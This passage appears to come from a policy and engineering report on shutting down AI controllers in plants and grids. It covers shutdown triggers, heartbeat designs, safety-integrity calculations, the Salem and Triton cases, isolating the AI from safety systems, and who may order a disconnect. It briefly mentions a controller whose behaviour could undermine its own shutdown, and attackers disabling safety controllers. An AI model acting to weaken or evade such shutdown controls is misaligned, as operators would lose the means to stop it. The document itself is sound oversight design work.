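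| Evidence of tampering | The model's file differs from the approved copy | An intruder with a valid password, or false sensor readings | An update that nobody recorded |

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the trigger sets off. A false trip stops the station and, in the earlier example, gives the dispatcher three hours before customers run short. A false handover wastes some fuel and an engineer's time, as long as the fallback works. Weak evidence should therefore lead only to a handover, while a trip should require crossing a physical limit or a deliberate human command. If false alarms of either kind are frequent, staff may also lose patience with the trigger and switch it off.

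A physical limit works whatever the cause, but it acts only after a quantity such as pressure is already out of range. The limit must also be set on the right quantity, which in the Iberian blackout was not frequency. Even an accurate measurement can mislead. When a substation loses its supply, the motors connected to it keep turning and generate a voltage whose frequency falls as they slow down. A relay that measures frequency can then respond as if the grid were short of generation. NERC's northeastern standard therefore requires planners to set conditions, such as low voltage, under which the relay must not act.

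Checking for unfamiliar conditions can give a warning before anything has gone wrong. The simplest check compares each reading with the range in the training data, and an inspector can verify it from a list. But it misses unfamiliar combinations, such as very cold gas with very high flow when the records include each but never both at once. Statistical methods can score how unusual a combination is, but someone must choose the score at which control passes to the fallback. A strict cutoff would cause handovers mainly in rare weather, when conditions are also hardest for the fallback to handle.

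A person can command a shutdown based on information that no instrument at the station can detect, such as a phone call from the developer about a newly discovered flaw. ONR's principles suggest that staff should be able to start a safety action at any time but not cancel one that is working correctly. Under that rule, the dispatcher could always turn the selector to the fallback controller but could not stop the SIS from closing the valves.

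Evidence of tampering needs the most care as a shutdown trigger, because an attacker can produce it on purpose. If a few suspicious log-in attempts were enough to shut down the station, an attacker could cut off the gas without getting in. Handing control to the fallback controller is a better response, provided the attacker can't reach that controller too.

Under the federal AI Kill Switch Act, a determination by the Secretary of Homeland Security triggers the shutdown. This may be a workable way to stop a model across the country, but it would not protect a plant that has 20 seconds to act.

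### Dead-man designs

A dead-man design acts when a signal of normal operation stops, whereas most triggers act when a sign of trouble appears. The name comes from the handle or pedal that a train driver has to hold down, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses. For a learned controller, the equivalent is a heartbeat, a short message it sends to the PLC at fixed intervals. If the heartbeat stops, the PLC switches to the fallback controller.

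*The Importance of Time*, from the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes the rule in IEC 61508 that the time between checks plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the process safety time. The station's learned controller sends targets once a minute, so detecting a failure from a missing target could take a minute, which is too slow for a hazard that takes 20 seconds. A separate heartbeat every second would be fast enough.

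The PLC shouldn't react to a single missed heartbeat. Suppose the network loses one message in a thousand at random. With one heartbeat per second, the PLC would hand over needlessly about 86 times a day. If it waited for three misses in a row, it would hand over needlessly about once in 32 years and still detect a real failure in about 3 seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false handovers would be more frequent, but the engineer can measure the losses and adjust the number of misses required.

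A heartbeat sent by a separate program on the server may continue after the model has frozen. In a better design, the PLC sends a new number with each request for targets and accepts only targets that are returned with that number and were computed from fresh readings. This shows that the model is running, but not that its targets are good, so the station still needs its pressure limits.

Dead-man designs that depend on a person have a similar weakness. A driver can wedge the pedal down, and a dispatcher who has to press a button every ten minutes to keep the AI connected will soon press it without looking at the screen.

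If a model that serves many sites fails, staggered delays can reduce the effect on the grid, but no site can wait longer than its own time limit. A battery may be able to hold its output safely for several minutes, while a site where a hazard develops in 20 seconds must switch at once, even if other sites wait.

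## How reliable and independent must the shutdown be?

None of the laws and bills on AI shutdown limits how often the shutdown may fail when a plant needs it. Process engineers have had a method for setting such a limit since 1998, when the IEC published IEC 61508, its general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. IEC 61511 applies the same method to process plants. Engineers work out how much protection the hazard requires, then design and test the shutdown to provide that much.

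### From a hazard to a number

A demand is an occasion when a plant needs its shutdown. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the shutdown fails on that occasion. If a plant has one demand every two years and its shutdown fails once in 100 demands, an accident should happen about once every 200 years.

To set a target, engineers run this calculation backwards. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, expresses the need for protection as a ratio:

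risk reduction needed = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

Suppose that once every two years the learned controller at the compressor station sends a target that would burst the pipe if nothing intervened, and that the owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The protection must then cut the frequency of bursts by a factor of 5,000. A spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure without electricity, might provide a factor of 10, the value Lundteigen gives such a valve in an example. The SIS must provide the remaining factor of 500, so it may fail no more than once in 500 demands, a PFD of 0.002.

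The standards divide PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The typical uses in the table come mostly from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*.

| Level | PFD | Worst case in the band | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | One failure in 10 demands | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One in 100 | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | One in 1,000 | Last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well |
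| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | One in 10,000 | Very rare in process plants; common in railway signalling |

The station's target of 0.002 is in the SIL 2 band, but so is a PFD of 0.009, which would allow a burst about every 2,200 years. An owner who reports only "SIL 2" has not shown that the shutdown is reliable enough for this hazard. HSE's typical figure for a person responding to an alarm, one failure in ten, is at the least reliable end of the SIL 1 band.

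Someone must choose the tolerable frequency used in the calculation. Lundteigen points out that this is difficult because it implies that some deaths are acceptable, if rare. The offshore oil industry often uses once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, and once in 100,000 years for individual events that could cause such a loss. If a legislature avoided the choice by requiring SIL 2 everywhere, the requirement would be excessive where a failed shutdown only wears out a pump, and too lax where a bad target could release toxic gas several times a year. It would be better for a technical regulator to set tolerable frequencies for different degrees of harm, and for each deployer to derive its PFD from them.

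The other input, the frequency without protection, is harder to estimate for a learned controller than for ordinary equipment. Companies have decades of failure records for valves and PLCs but none for a newly trained model, and retraining a model may make its old record irrelevant. A learned controller should get no better treatment than a conventional one. IEC 61511 doesn't let designers assume that an ordinary control system will cause a demand less often than about once in 11 years. Lundteigen counts the control system as protection only when something else causes the problem, and then for a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10.

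The owner can correct the estimate by counting how often the controller pushes the station to its trip limit. If that happens every month instead of every two years, the PFD is no longer the right measure. For functions that face more than about one demand a year, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, because a demand will probably occur before the next test finds a hidden fault.

### Calculating the chance of failure

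A safety system may sit idle for years, so faults can stay hidden in it. A shutoff valve that has rusted open looks like a healthy open valve until something orders it to close. Technicians look for such faults with a proof test at fixed intervals. For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve in a row, Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives this approximation:

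PFD ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that would prevent a shutdown and go unnoticed until the channel is tested or needed, and τ is the time between tests. The channel works just after a test. The chance that it has since failed grows steadily to λ × τ just before the next test, so the average over the interval is λ × τ / 2.

If the station's channel has 2 such failures per million hours, it fails about once in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give a PFD of 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing the same equipment every five years gives about 0.044, which is SIL 1. Neither figure meets the target of 0.002. To reach it with one channel, the owner would have to test every 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks. A full test of the shutoff valves may interrupt the gas.

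The alternative is to add a second channel that can trip the station by itself, so that the shutdown fails only if both channels have failed. If the two were completely independent, yearly tests would give a PFD of about 0.0001. In practice, one cause can disable both. Lundteigen's examples of these common-cause failures include two valves with the same undersized actuator and two pressure sensors that technicians calibrated with the same faulty procedure. If β is the share of failures that affect both channels, the formula becomes:

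PFD ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × τ)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × τ ÷ 2

The left-hand term is the chance that both channels fail separately, and the right-hand term is the chance of a common-cause failure. Lundteigen gives 1 to 10 per cent as the usual range for β. With β at 10 per cent and yearly tests, the terms are 0.00008 and 0.00088, for a total of about 0.001.

| Arrangement | Tested yearly | Tested every five years |
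|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.009 (SIL 2) | 0.044 (SIL 1) |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.0001 (SIL 3) | 0.0026 (SIL 2) |
| Two channels, 10% common-cause failures | 0.001 (border of SIL 2 and 3) | 0.0065 (SIL 2) |

The station now meets its target, provided the owner keeps testing every year. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from common causes, so a third channel of the same kind would lower the PFD only from 0.00096 to 0.00088. Reducing β from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to about 0.0002. An owner who already has two channels should therefore spend any further money on making them different from each other.

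Each extra channel can also trip the station by mistake, so many plants use three channels and trip only when any two agree. At the station, this arrangement would have a PFD of about 0.0011, slightly worse than with two channels, but one faulty sensor could no longer cut off the gas.

These figures treat each channel as one unit. When engineers calculate the parts separately, they add the PFDs of the sensors, logic and valves. In Lundteigen's example, with three sensors, one logic unit and two valves, the total is 0.00075 without common-cause failures and 0.0022 with them, which lowers the function from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The same addition applies to people, so a shutdown that depends on a dispatcher who misses one alarm in ten has a PFD of about 0.1, even with very reliable valves.

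### Faults the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that equipment fails at a constant rate, that a test finds every hidden fault, and that a repair leaves the equipment as good as new. Tests often miss some faults. If the station's yearly test of a single channel missed one fault in ten, and those faults stayed in place for ten years, the PFD would rise from 0.009 to about 0.017 and the channel would drop to SIL 1. The calculation also leaves out time when a technician has bypassed the shutdown for maintenance.

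A larger omission is systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design, programming, installation or procedures. Equipment with such a fault fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and it may pass every test until then. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector that is in perfect order but may never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place. Manufacturers leave these faults out of their failure rates because they can't know how customers will install the product. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to cause more failures in service than random breakdowns do. Failure rates from real plants include some of these faults because investigators often can't find the original cause. An owner should therefore prefer those rates to the manufacturer's figures.

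Software has only systematic faults. If two channels run the same program, an error in it disables both at the same moment, whatever β the engineer chose for the hardware. The standards therefore also use the SIL to set how much care the work requires. A SIL 3 function needs stricter programming rules, more checking and more tolerance of hardware faults than a SIL 1 function, and the designer must meet these requirements even if the PFD is good.

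Two copies of one trained model have the same weakness, so given the same readings, they will usually choose the same bad target. Comparing them therefore protects against a failed server but not against a gap in the training data. The formula also has no term for a controller whose own behaviour makes a shutdown less likely to succeed.

### Two breakers at Salem

The best-known case of a common-cause failure in a shutdown system occurred at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The electricity that held up the reactor's control rods passed through two circuit breakers in series. Like the two channels at the compressor station, each breaker could trigger a shutdown alone. If either opened, the rods lost power and dropped into the core, an emergency shutdown called a scram.

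On 25 February 1983, the protection system at Salem correctly signalled a scram, but neither breaker opened, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper from the NRC's office for operating data, describes this failure and another three days earlier as the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. Both failures happened at low power and caused no damage.

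According to the NRC, the plant's staff recognised the earlier failure only on 26 February, when they looked again at the computer's printout of the sequence of events. A quick manual scram had ended that incident, so the plant went on operating for three days with a shutdown system that had already failed.

What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* attributes the failure to mechanical binding in the same part of both breakers, after improper maintenance had worn them. That part was designed to fail safe by opening the breaker when it lost voltage. After Salem, plants added a coil that opens the breakers when it receives power, according to a later NRC analysis. A breaker with both mechanisms can still open if either a release jams or the supply is lost, but not if the breaker itself seizes.

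The NRC was already considering a wider rule. Its staff had estimated years earlier that a failure to scram with potentially serious consequences might occur about twice in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and had recommended a target of once in a million years. Their report also mentions a separate scram system that would work in a different way, but the staff found no fully acceptable design for one. The regulator and the industry spent the 1970s exchanging studies and counter-studies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. In July 1983, less than five months after the Salem failures, the staff asked the NRC's commissioners to approve a final rule (Dircks, 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*). The NRC adopted the rule in June 1984.

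The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, prescribes equipment instead of a probability. Under eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that starts its backup cooling water automatically and is diverse from the trip system "from sensor output to final actuation device". The other requirements vary by reactor type. At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, for example, they included a diverse scram system and a diverse way to stop the turbine, according to Middle South Utilities' *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988).

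The NRC's own advisers questioned this remedy. According to the NRC record of one meeting, they noted that bad maintenance and bad management had caused the failure at Salem, and asked how adding a diverse scram system would solve that problem. They also complained that nobody had convincingly shown how reliable the existing trip systems were, or how reliable the NRC wanted them to be. The criticism is fair, because a careless owner can neglect both kinds of equipment. Some evidence also suggests that the trouble was local. NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, which covers 50 facilities, reports malfunctions of the same trip device at only two sites besides Salem. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the rule came too late, after other measures had reduced the hazard.

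Diversity still helps when maintenance is poor, because different devices wear out in different ways and at different times. It is also useful to lawmakers because it is easier to verify than a PFD. An inspector can see in an afternoon whether two shutdown devices work on different principles, but experts in the nuclear industry argued for a decade about whether a PFD was 0.001 or 0.0001. A shutdown law for AI could require both a calculated PFD and a diverse backup wherever a failed shutdown could kill people. It should also require the owner to check after every manual shutdown whether the automatic one would have worked.

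### Keeping the AI out of the shutdown

Process plants keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) apart from the basic control system because a control system failure is one of the main reasons they need the SIS. If both systems depend on the same part, a single fault can create the danger and disable the protection against it.

For example, suppose the learned controller and the SIS at the compressor station share a pressure sensor that starts to read 8 bar low. When the true pressure is 70 bar, the controller receives a reading of 62, so it raises the compressor's speed. When the pressure reaches 80 bar, the most the pipe can safely hold, the SIS receives a reading of 72 and does nothing, because its trip limit is 73. The controller and the SIS logic have both responded normally to the readings they received, and the only fault is the sensor's calibration.

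Lundteigen (2026) writes in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that safety systems need their own sensors, logic and final devices to be independent. A shutdown that protects against an AI should also have its own power, network connections and settings.

| Part | What can go wrong if the AI shares it | Separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One false reading causes a bad target and prevents the trip | The SIS has its own sensors; the AI may receive copies of the readings |
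| Logic | A crash or faulty update on the AI's server stops the shutdown too | A separate device that runs no learned program |
| Power | One blown fuse disables both | A separate supply, or equipment that goes to its safe state without power |
| Network | Traffic from the AI's server delays the stop command | A dedicated wire for the command |
| Final device | The AI's command holds open a valve that the shutdown must close | A separate valve or breaker, or a shutdown signal that always overrides |
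| Settings | The AI, or someone using its account, changes the trip limit | Only a person at the equipment can change settings |

The AI must not be able to write to any of these parts. Reading is less dangerous, and the learned controller can use a copy of the SIS's pressure readings if the connection carries data only from the SIS to the controller.

The same test applies to the selector that disconnects the AI. If the selector is an on-screen button whose software runs on the AI's server, the dispatcher cannot take back control when the server freezes. A relay that interrupts the permission signal to the PLC does not depend on the server.

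Complete separation is expensive, so some plants let their shutdown systems share equipment. Lundteigen describes offshore plants where the ordinary process shutdown and the emergency shutdown close the same large valve, each through its own small pilot valve. The two systems are only partly independent, because neither can close a main valve that has seized. Lundteigen reproduces older Norwegian estimates that put the share of common-cause failures at 10 per cent for two pilot valves on one main valve and 5 per cent for pilot valves on different main valves. An owner whose systems share a valve should use the higher figure in the calculation and report the result.

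An AI can also weaken a shutdown without being connected to it. If a model that forecasts maintenance recommended testing the SIS every five years instead of every year, and the owner agreed, the PFD of a single channel would rise fivefold. The shutdown also depends on AI if an engineer has a language model write the safety program. This is a greater concern if a similar model runs the plant, because both models may make the same mistake. A law that requires independence should therefore leave test intervals, trip limits and the final check of the safety program to people who do not rely on the AI to decide them.

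In some industries, the safety system can't be separated from normal control. Lundteigen gives the examples of railway signalling and machinery, where any failure of normal control can immediately be dangerous. Engineers there build the whole control system to the standard of a safety system. A learned controller used there would itself have to meet the requirements for a safety function.

### Can the shutdown itself use AI?

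One argument for using AI in a safety function is that a learned detector could recognise a developing leak from a combination of readings that are each within their limits, or detect smoke on a camera before it reaches a sensor. The standards offer little support for such use so far.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports a slightly weaker restriction: the software part of the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. On either reading, a designer would struggle to give an AI system the properties that the standard expects of safety software. Engineers must be able to understand the program, predict what it will do, and check it against its specification, which for a trained model is implicit in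 the training data.

Engineers once had similar doubts about PLCs. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, and many specialists objected that software was opaque, hard to verify and too easy to change. The IEC 61508 standard eventually addressed these objections, and programmable safety systems are now normal. AI may follow the same course, but standards for reviewing PLC programs were possible because a reviewer can read the rules in a program one by one, and nobody can yet review a large neural network that way.

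The most detailed guidance is a technical report by the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. A technical report informs designers but places no requirements on them. The text, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: designers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
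- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

The report places deep learning models mostly in Class II or III. It also grades AI by how it is used. Level A AI is used inside the safety function, and Level B AI is used as a tool to develop that function. Levels C and D cover AI outside the safety function. Level C AI still affects the function indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs it, while Level D AI is separated and restricted well enough to have no effect on the function.

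The learned controller at the compressor station is outside the SIS, but its targets can push the pressure to the trip limit, so it belongs at Level C. If it is also a Class III technology, then according to the report, there is no known way to make it safe enough. The owner could try to move it to Level D by narrowing the range of speeds that the PLC accepts until no permitted target can bring the pressure near 73 bar. The station would lose some efficiency, but its safety would no longer depend on how well anyone understands the model. The controller could also keep learning while it operates, which the report's scheme allows only at Level D.

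KAN, Germany's commission for workplace safety standards, criticises this scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary on a draft of the report. It objects that the levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, and that the classes depend on whether a technology fits the safety standards instead of on the technology's features. That makes the classes partly circular, since the report exists because the standards don't cover AI. A regulator could still combine the levels, which depend on connections that an inspector can trace, with the plant's own hazard analysis.

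ISO/IEC TS 22440 will turn the report into a specification in three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI. The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to it. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the edition's first part, covers Class I software, and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software but allows designers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs such software. The draft of the part on software also lists Class III, but its wording, which BSI reproduces, doesn't make clear how the standard would apply.

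| Document | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Current |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed on 13 November; still in development |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April |
| IEC 61511, 2016 edition | Current, with a 2017 amendment |

The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. If TS 22440 isn't ready by then, the standard will allow Class II software under conditions nobody has published. The new edition will also bring other changes that matter for a shutdown, including requirements on common-cause failures in the hardware part and, according to the IEC (2026), on how independent the people who check a safety system must be.

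For now, a law can reasonably require that the shutdown work without any learned component. A learned detector could still trigger a shutdown in addition to the fixed limits, as long as it could never prevent or delay one. If the detector failed, the plant would have the same protection as it would without the detector.

### A switch that attackers can reach

The calculations above deal with accidental failures, but the failures an attacker causes are not random. Someone who breaks into a safety system can disable every identical channel at once and choose the moment when the plant most needs them.

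In 2017, intruders used malicious software known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The software twice caused a fault in the controllers, which responded by going to their safe state and shutting down the plant. The plant lost production, but nobody was hurt. In an indictment made public in 2022, US prosecutors described the software as designed to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. If the intruders had made no mistake, the operators might not have learned that their protection was gone until they needed it.

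The case supports the objection to shutdown laws that a remote shutdown switch is one more thing to attack, and that requiring one at every station gives attackers the same target everywhere. The draft of IEC 61508 will not resolve this objection. According to BSI, it requires designers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but refers them to separate security standards, mainly IEC 62443, for the precautions.

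Allowing only switches at the equipment would be the simplest response, and it works in a plant with staff on site day and night. At the compressor station, though, a technician might need an hour to arrive, while a bad target can bring the pressure to the trip limit in minutes. Remote work is also becoming more common. *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems in the Petroleum Industry* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2022) describes oil companies putting fewer people on offshore platforms and sending more information ashore. Automatic handover can't fully replace a remote switch, because somebody must still be able to act on a warning from the developer.

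How much harm an attacker could do with the switch depends on what it controls. A false trip does far more damage than a false handover, so the risk of attack is a strong objection to a remote trip but a much weaker one to a remote disconnect. The objection to a disconnect is stronger if the fallback is poor, because an attacker could wait for the coldest evening of the year, when the default targets are least suitable.

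An attacker could also try to block the switch to stop the dispatcher from disconnecting a faulty AI. Ordinary breakdowns have the same effect. If the SCADA link is down for 44 hours a year, the dispatcher can't use the switch about 0.5 per cent of the time, which adds 0.005 to its PFD and rules out SIL 3. A dead-man design on the link solves both problems, because losing the link then disconnects the AI.

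A law could allow remote disconnection on four conditions:

- The remote command can disconnect the AI but never reconnect it, which takes a person at the station.
- The connection that carries the command gives no access to the SIS.
- A physical switch at the station works without the network.
- The fallback takes over if the link fails.

An intruder who got past the dispatcher's password could then force the station onto its fallback controller, but could not restore the AI's authority or change the trip limit.

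A developer's switch for a hosted model is a more valuable target, because one stolen password could disconnect hundreds of sites. The developer can make theft harder, for instance by requiring two people to approve a general stop, but can't rule it out. The 300 battery sites in the earlier example need the same gradual, staggered handover for a false stop as for a genuine one, so an owner who has prepared for a genuine stop is largely prepared for a false one.

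## Who may order a shutdown, and who must obey?

At the compressor station, a technician, the dispatcher, the owner and the model's developer might each be able to disconnect the learned controller. A shutdown law must specify which of them may do so without asking anyone, whose orders they must follow, and when they may refuse. The AI bills specify little of this. Montana's first draft named nobody, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to one cabinet secretary. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The rules for chemical plants and power grids are much more specific on these questions.

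### Chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, regulates plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the employer to write an emergency shutdown procedure that states the conditions requiring a shutdown and includes "the assignment of shutdown responsibility to qualified operators". The engineers therefore decide in advance when the plant must stop, and the operator on duty only has to recognise when those conditions are met. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, *Operating procedures*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same wording.

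The OSHA rule also makes it harder for an employer to neglect the procedures once they are written. The employer must certify every year that they are current. It must train operators in emergency shutdown before they work on the process, repeat the training at least every three years, and record how it checked that each person understood. An inspector can ask an operator which readings would lead them to shut down the plant and compare the answer with the written procedure.

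Installing a learned controller would almost certainly count as a change of technology under the rule. The employer would then have to consider the effect on safety, revise the operating procedures and train the operators before startup. But the rule concerns chemical releases and doesn't mention AI, so a plant could comply with a list of shutdown conditions that includes a leaking vessel but not a controller that starts sending abnormal targets.

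The rule exempts remote facilities that staff visit only periodically, which would probably include the compressor station. Authority most needs to be clear at these sites because no operator is there to take it. Such sites may also become more common. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time.

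### Power grids

Many companies share a grid, so somebody has to be able to give orders to the others. NERC's standards give this power to three kinds of organisation. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its area, a balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region.

These organisations have a duty to act as well as a right to. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4, 2017) requires a reliability coordinator to address the reliability of its area, either directly or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) puts the same duty on transmission operators and balancing authorities. The penalty table in *Reliability Coordination* classes any failure by a coordinator to act as a severe violation. An operator who waits to see what happens is therefore also taking a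 legal risk.

The companies that run power plants and local distribution lines must comply with each instruction. TOP-001-6 lets them refuse only if they physically can't carry it out or if doing so would violate "safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". They can't refuse because of cost or because they disagree. A company that can't comply has to inform whoever gave the instruction, and auditors can ask it for a copy of the requirement it relied on. NERC's *Reliability Coordination — Responsibilities and Authorities* (2005), a version of the coordinators' standard, explains that the notice must be immediate so that the coordinator has time to try something else.

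The duty to obey doesn't depend on anyone declaring an emergency. A drafting note in NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2014) quotes the federal energy regulator's view that directives should be mandatory at all times. Control room staff then don't have to argue about whether a situation is serious enough while it deteriorates.

A shutdown law could copy most of this, with two changes. Suppose a gas-fired power station runs on a learned controller that its staff can't override. If the grid operator tells the station to cut its output, the owner might claim that the station physically couldn't comply. The law should rule out that excuse, because the owner chose a controller it couldn't disconnect. The law should also add software developers to the list of who must obey. Under these standards, a grid operator can instruct a power station to change its output, but it can't instruct the company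 that hosts the station's model.

### What hesitation costs

On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil to shore through a pipeline they shared with Piper. Their crews kept pumping after they knew of the fire, and oil flowed back through Piper's broken pipework and burned. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire grew enormously.

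Many accounts attribute the delay to managers who believed they needed permission from the company's onshore office and knew what a stoppage would cost. Stopping oil production on the neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, would not have saved everyone, since the pipelines already held a great deal of high-pressure gas. But their own equipment was working properly, so no automatic trip would have stopped production, and somebody had to decide to do it for the sake of another platform.

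The same could happen on a gas pipeline with a learned controller. If the pipe bursts downstream of a compressor station, the pressure at the break falls, and a controller trained to maintain delivery pressure may speed up the compressor and feed the leak. The dispatcher therefore needs authority over every station that can push gas towards the break, including any that belong to another company.

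The blackout of 14 August 2003 also involved a decision that nobody made in time. Control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did not notice that their alarm software had failed, while power lines sagged into trees and disconnected one after another. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated, by about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. Nobody did this, and a critical line failed some 20 minutes later. About 50 million people in the two countries lost power.

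Unclear authority was only part of the problem in Ohio, because operators without alarms also didn't know how serious the situation was. Still, the task force asked for a clearer division of roles between the regional coordinators and the utilities. NERC's standards, which were voluntary in 2003, became legally binding in the United States in 2007.

### Seven possible authorities

At least seven parties might claim the right to order the shutdown of an AI at a plant. The table compares them for a station like the invented one. The times are rough estimates that assume the party already has the authority and the means to use it.

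| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field operator | The equipment in front of them, but not the rest of the line | Seconds at the selector; an hour if they have to drive there | One station at most |
| Control room | Readings and alarms from the whole line | Minutes, mostly for the diagnosis | One station, or several if the diagnosis is wrong |
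| Plant owner | Staff reports, contracts and costs | Minutes to hours | All of the owner's sites |
| AI vendor | The model's outputs and its use by many customers, but not the state of the valves | Seconds once it decides | Every site that uses the model |
| Grid operator | Frequency, voltage and power flows, but nothing inside the software | Minutes | Local supply of power, and gas if compressors run on electricity |
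| Regulator | Audits, filings and incident reports | Days to months | Every plant of one type |
| National government | Intelligence, and reports from many companies | Hours to days | Whole industries |

There is good reason to let the field operator and the control room disconnect the AI without asking anyone, since they can see the plant's condition and can generally do the least damage by mistake. The parties who could do the most damage generally know the least about any one site, but they should still have some authority. The vendor, for example, can know that the same model has started to fail at 40 other stations, which a technician at one station can't.

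A regulator is too slow to catch a bad target, but it can find out which utilities depend on AI. In September, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reported that the state's regulators had begun to do this and had warned that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

The vendor's authority is changing fastest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI uses an AI to monitor its other agents and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could stop a dangerous agent in seconds, without waiting for an engineer. But the monitor would probably have no information about whether a suspicious account drafts emails or runs a compressor. A vendor that sells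 to plants should therefore mark the accounts that can control equipment, so that stopping one also alerts the plant's control room.

The commentator Goryachev points out that a customer's authority to shut down a provider's model covers only the customer's own integration. The customer can revoke the agent's credentials and take it offline in its own systems, but the provider is responsible for the model itself. This authority is enough for the compressor station, because the selector works without the provider's help.

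Orders from these parties will sometimes conflict. The vendor may tell the station's owner to disconnect the model on an evening when the pipeline's customers need every cubic metre. If the fallback works, the station can meet both demands, because it can keep pumping without the AI. An order to disconnect should therefore prevail over an order to stay connected, whoever gives it. An owner who refuses should have to show that disconnecting would be dangerous and say when it will be safe.

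An order to trip the station cuts off the gas, unlike an order to remove the AI's control authority. The vendor and the government shouldn't be able to order a trip, since neither can see who is downstream. They should be able to require that the AI lose its control authority by a certain time, but the control room operators should choose the sequence of steps.

### Protecting the person who turns the switch

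An operator who expects blame for a mistaken shutdown and no credit for a correct one has a strong incentive to wait. A mistaken shutdown causes a visible loss, and everyone knows who did it. When a shutdown prevents an accident, nobody can prove that the accident would have happened.

The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended that legislators and regulators shield operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. It also wanted officials to affirm publicly that such cutoffs are not a sign of failure.

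US rules for offshore oil and gas, which the regulator strengthened in 2013 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, give the authority to even more people. Anyone on the platform may stop work that poses an imminent danger, and the company may not retaliate. The company must also identify one person with final authority on the platform and make sure everyone knows who it is. That person makes the decisions after a stoppage.

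An AI shutdown law could protect any employee who disconnects a learned controller in good faith, even if engineers later find that it was working properly. The law should also protect an employee who refuses to reconnect it. Protection should cover penalties short of dismissal, such as losing a bonus paid for hours run under the AI. Virginia's HB 1521 would shield the deployer when its AI fails, but it does not specifically protect an employee who switches the AI off.

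Operators who face no penalty for disconnecting the AI may do it too often. A needless handover does little harm, and if operators keep making them, the owner learns that they need training or that the controller behaves in ways they can't follow. A needless trip does more harm, so protection for a trip could depend on whether the operator followed the written shutdown conditions or honestly believed that people were in danger. Sabotage should not be protected in either case.

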